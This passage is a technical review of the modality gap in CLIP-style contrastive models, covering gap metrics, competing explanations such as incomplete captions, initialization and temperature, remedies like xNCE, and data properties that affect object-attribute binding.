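### Measuring the modality gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, called L2M. With N matching pairs of embeddings x and y, all of length one,

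$$\mathrm{L2M}=\Big\lVert \frac1N\sum_i x_i-\frac1N\sum_i y_i\Big\rVert$$

L2M ignores whether the right pictures and captions are close together, and a given distance means more in a model that uses only a small part of the space. Schrodi and colleagues therefore add the Relative Modality Gap:

$$\mathrm{RMG}=\frac{D_{pair}}{D_{within}+D_{pair}}$$

D_pair is the average distance between a picture and its own caption, and D_within is the average distance between two pictures or two captions. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. RMG is 0 when every picture coincides with its caption. When RMG is above 0.5, a picture and its caption are, on average, further apart than two unrelated pictures or two unrelated captions.

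In the digit models, the gap shrank as captions named more attributes. When captions named all five, training almost completely closed the initially large gap. The team then trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. One model trained on full captions, one on a random half of each caption, and one on a random quarter. The images and training settings were identical, and the gap was smallest with full captions.

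Filtering out poorly matched pairs also lowered the RMG. On COCO photographs, a model trained on a large unfiltered web collection had an RMG of 0.60, while those of models trained on filtered versions ranged from 0.51 to 0.59. This is weaker evidence than the caption experiment because filtering also changes which pictures a model trains on.

### How incomplete captions could separate the embeddings

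Schrodi and colleagues explain the gap through the two parts of the loss. One part rewards similarity between matching pairs, but incomplete captions limit how similar those pairs can become. Once they reach that limit, training can lower the loss further only through the other part, by making wrong pairs less similar. CLIP's loss compares pictures only with captions, so moving all pictures away from all captions makes every wrong pair less similar.

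But such a move also makes every right pair less similar. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, use a simplified model that shows what remains. Let every image embedding have the value g in one coordinate and every text embedding −g. If x and y are the remaining parts, rescaled to length one, the similarity is

$$(1-g^2)\,x\cdot y \;-\; g^2$$

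The last term is the same for every pair, so the softmax cancels it. The gap affects the loss only by multiplying all differences in similarity by 1 − g². In CLIP, the average image and text embeddings are 0.82 apart. If that whole distance lay along one such coordinate, g would be 0.41, and the effect would be the same as lowering CLIP's scaling factor from 100 to about 83.

The gap can therefore make the model's probabilities less extreme, which lowers the loss when several captions fit a picture equally well. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the full-caption model on quarter captions. They let the scaling factor change in one run and froze it at about 80 in the other. Both runs reached a similar level of uncertainty, but the gap grew much more in the run with the frozen factor, apparently because the scaling factor could no longer make the probabilities less extreme.

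This can't be the full explanation for OpenAI's CLIP. Its scaling factor ended at the cap of 100, which suggests that more extreme probabilities would still have lowered the loss on average. Schrodi and colleagues note that the embeddings can adjust uncertainty separately for each input, whereas the scaling factor is the same for every input. The gap might therefore still help with ambiguous pictures, but the fine-tuning experiment measured only overall uncertainty.

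### Two coordinates are enough to tell images from text

A few dimensions can be enough to create a gap between image and text embeddings. In CLIP ViT-B/16, most coordinates have similar averages for images and captions, but a few differ greatly. Plotting just two of these, the one with the largest average for images and the one with the largest for text, separates the two kinds of embedding perfectly. This works because the pair's values stay in different ranges for images and captions, regardless of their content.

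Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction is enough to separate images from text if it doesn't have to line up with a coordinate. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, one direction separated the two without error and accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text averages.

Image and text embeddings can still disagree after the gap between them is removed. When Schrodi and colleagues set the coordinates that differed most between the two to zero and rescaled the embeddings, the gap closed but accuracy dropped sharply, then only partly recovered as they removed more coordinates. They also ranked the classes of several image datasets by similarity to one another, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings. For CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, the two rankings disagreed on about half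 of all comparisons, as unrelated rankings would, and moving all the image embeddings by the same vector can't fix that disagreement.

In Sharma and Saxena's experiments, much of the accuracy loss seems to come from the rescaling. Mean retrieval recall fell from 0.851 to 0.707 after they removed the main direction and rescaled. Correcting for the rescaling, without restoring the direction, raised it to 0.844. The effect of closing the gap also depends on the method and the task. Subtracting the full average from each kind of embedding raised classification accuracy by 2.5 points and greatly improved search over a mixed collection of images and texts, but slightly worsened ordinary retrieval.

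Comparisons between models are no clearer. Among the 98 models, those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better, probably because larger models have both larger gaps and better performance. When Schrodi and colleagues compared only models trained on the same dataset, seven of ten correlations between RMG and performance were negative, but only three of the ten were statistically significant, and one of those was positive. This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the gap is worth reducing.

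### Is the gap there from the start?

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*, and they explained it differently. They showed that the gap exists before any training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights have different cones, so their outputs start far apart.

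They argued that the loss then preserves the separation. When they moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss increased, and it was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. This held at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01 (the inverse of its scaling factor), but at higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

"Mind the Gap" already showed that the starting position is not the only cause. When the text embeddings were rotated before training so that the gap was almost zero, training opened it again. In a simulation with six pairs, removing two pairs whose embeddings were closer to the wrong partner eliminated the force that kept the modalities apart. Incomplete captions could cause such mismatches, so the explanation based on captions overlaps with this one.

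Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, proposed that the loss creates the gap even when there is only one modality. Schrodi and colleagues repeated their idealised experiment with two image encoders that started with the same weights and received the same pictures. In a second version, one encoder received a randomly cropped copy half the time. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, also used two encoders with the same starting weights, but gave each its own view of a handwritten digit, altered by random rotation, cropping and noise.

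| Experiment | Distance between averages at the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Liang: images and captions, normal start | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang: images and captions, gap removed at the start | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Schrodi: identical pictures | 0 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi: one picture cropped half of the time | 0 | 0.27 |
| Mager: two altered views, temperature 0.01 | About 0 | 0.75 |
| Mager: two altered views, temperature 0.09 | About 0 | 0.07 |

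The datasets and models differ, so only large differences are meaningful. The loss produced hardly any gap with identical pictures, but a large gap with two altered views and a low temperature. Neither view contained more information than the other, so an information imbalance can't have caused the gap in Mager and colleagues' experiment. But each view contained details that the other encoder couldn't predict, such as that view's noise and rotation. The gap seems to depend on information that the two inputs don't share, whether the excess is on one side or both.

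Mager and colleagues' analysis also depends on pairs that the model can't match correctly. At a low temperature, the loss on such a pair is roughly the difference in similarity between the best wrong answer and the right one, divided by the temperature. If the wrong answer has a similarity of 0.53, the right one 0.50, and the temperature is 0.01, the loss is about 3. Moving all the similarities halfway towards their average reduces the loss to about 1.5 without changing any ranking. A gap shrinks the differences between similarities in the same way.

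### Closing the gap without changing the captions

CLIP's loss compares pictures only with captions, so it doesn't penalise picture embeddings and caption embeddings for drifting apart. Mager and colleagues' remedy, xNCE, swaps some pictures and captions between the two sides of the comparison, so some wrong answers come from the same modality as the item being matched. If the modalities separate, these wrong answers become more similar to that item than the right answer is, and the loss rises.

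They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with both losses. Swapping 1% of the batch reduced the distance between the averages from 0.88 to 0.12. The correct caption ranked first for 75.8% of pictures in both cases, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 51.9% to 54.0%. Swapping half the batch reduced the distance to 0.05 but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 46.3%.

The captions were the same for both losses, so incomplete captions alone are not enough to maintain a large gap. The loss must also allow the modalities to separate. Some difference remained after 1% swapping, since a linear probe could still tell images from text 74% of the time.

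Two theoretical papers disagree about why training leaves a gap between image and text embeddings when a better solution exists. In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that the loss is lowest when there is no gap, even if each modality's embeddings start in a narrow cone. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which embeddings fill only some of the available directions. If images and captions collapse into two different hyperplanes, the gap can't shrink below the smallest angle between the hyperplanes.

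Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, argue that a gap can form without collapse. In their simulations, embeddings that initially varied equally in all directions still ended with a gap. They prove that when the embeddings form two tight, distant clusters, training first removes the variation along the line between the clusters. If pictures and captions are matched roughly one to one, training then aligns them in every other direction without changing the distance between the clusters. The loss still approaches zero because each picture is closer to its own caption than to any other.

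The two results are compatible because Yi and colleagues describe the lowest possible loss, while Chowers and colleagues describe where training stops. Both results concern pairs that can be matched consistently. In a toy example by Schrodi and colleagues, two of six pairs contradicted the others, and even the best possible arrangement had a gap.

A gap present at the start of training can shrink, but slowly. Yaras and colleagues prove that, with a learned temperature and once pairs are well matched, the gap closes no faster than 1/(log t)² in training time t. Extending training from 10,000 to 100 million steps would lower that bound only by a factor of four. This may help explain why large CLIP models keep a gap, while Schrodi and colleagues' digit models, trained on simple pictures with complete captions, nearly closed theirs.

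The initial separation, the low temperature and the one-sided comparisons can all contribute to the gap. Information imbalance is the best-supported explanation for why the gap's size changes with the captions, but there isn't equally good evidence that it is the gap's only cause.

### Training data that let CLIP learn binding

Captions also affect whether CLIP learns which attribute belongs to which object. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, extended the digit dataset to pictures with two digits, such as a small yellow 7 and a large blue 4. They trained small CLIP models and tested whether they chose the right caption over one with an attribute swapped. They counted only cases in which the model recognised the attribute of both digits, so that any error was a failure of binding.

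They varied four properties of the data:

- how many pictures show two objects,
- how many captions describe both,
- how many attributes each caption gives per object, and
- how often one object is salient, which here means that it is in the centre and the caption always mentions it first.

They labelled 100 images from CC12M by hand to find realistic values. The "ideal" data had two objects in every image and caption, an average of 3.5 attributes per object, and no salient object.

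| Binding accuracy (%) | Colour | Size | Fractures | Rotation | Swelling | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic data | 50 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 53 | 50 |
| Realistic data, larger embedding and batch | 55 | 65 | 50 | 74 | 55 | 55 |
| Realistic data, swapped captions added as wrong answers | 77 | 76 | 55 | 75 | 56 | 62 |
| Ideal data | 95 | 91 | 62 | 92 | 66 | 90 |
| Ideal data, larger embedding and batch | **100** | **98** | **98** | **100** | **99** | **99** |

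The architecture and the loss evidently allow binding, at least in this small setting. Gurung and colleagues conclude that a larger embedding and batch don't enable binding on realistic data. That is too strong, because together they raised accuracy to 74% for rotation and 65% for size, where guessing would give 50%. The data made a much larger difference, though. Accuracy followed the same trends on combinations of digit and attribute that were missing from training, so the models had not just memorised each combination.

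Salience reduced binding accuracy the most. Accuracy dropped when some pictures had a salient object and was very low when more than 75% did. In the hand-labelled sample, over 90% of pictures had one. If captions nearly always describe the most prominent object, its attributes are usually enough to find the right picture, so the model doesn't need to record which object they belong to.

Binding improved as captions described more attributes per object, up to about 3.5, and then got worse. When a caption gives many attributes, the unordered list is enough to identify the picture, since few others in the batch share it. Complete captions can therefore reduce object bias and the modality gap while making binding less necessary for the training task.

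The linear map that Koishigarina and colleagues applied to the text embeddings also improved binding without consistently reducing the gap. The gap shrank on COCO and on two of the three computer-generated datasets, but grew slightly on the third, CLEVR, even though binding improved there too.

Gurung and colleagues suggest writing new captions that sometimes leave out the salient object. They have not tested this on photographs, where other factors could outweigh the effects they found.

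### Which heads produce the asymmetry?

All these experiments measure final embeddings, so they show that captions change what the encoders represent, but they don't show which attention heads change. The closest head-level studies, by Yasser and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues, looked for heads responsible for gender bias and background errors, not object bias or the modality gap.

Mean ablation can't find the heads behind the gap, because the gap is itself a difference between averages. Apart from the final rescaling, one could mean-ablate every head in the image encoder and leave the average image embedding exactly where it was. A better approach would project each head's average contribution onto the direction ĝ that separates the modalities:

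$$\hat g\cdot \mathbb{E}[M(I)] = \sum_{l,h}\hat g\cdot\mathbb{E}[c_{l,h}] + \text{MLP terms} + \text{constant terms}$$

Here c is a head's contribution summed over all tokens. The same calculation works for the text encoder's heads. The start token is a plausible source of the gap in that encoder, because what heads copy from it could shift all text embeddings in the same direction. Some of the gap may not come from heads, since the class token's starting value is also the same for every image.

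To study object bias, researchers could calculate MOAD separately for each head's output and compare models trained on complete and incomplete captions. The digit models have only 24 heads in the image encoder and 48 in the text encoder, so every head could be checked. If incomplete captions weaken the heads that carry attributes, their outputs should vary less with colour or size. If the heads are unchanged and only the final projection differs, the class token should still contain the attribute information before that projection.
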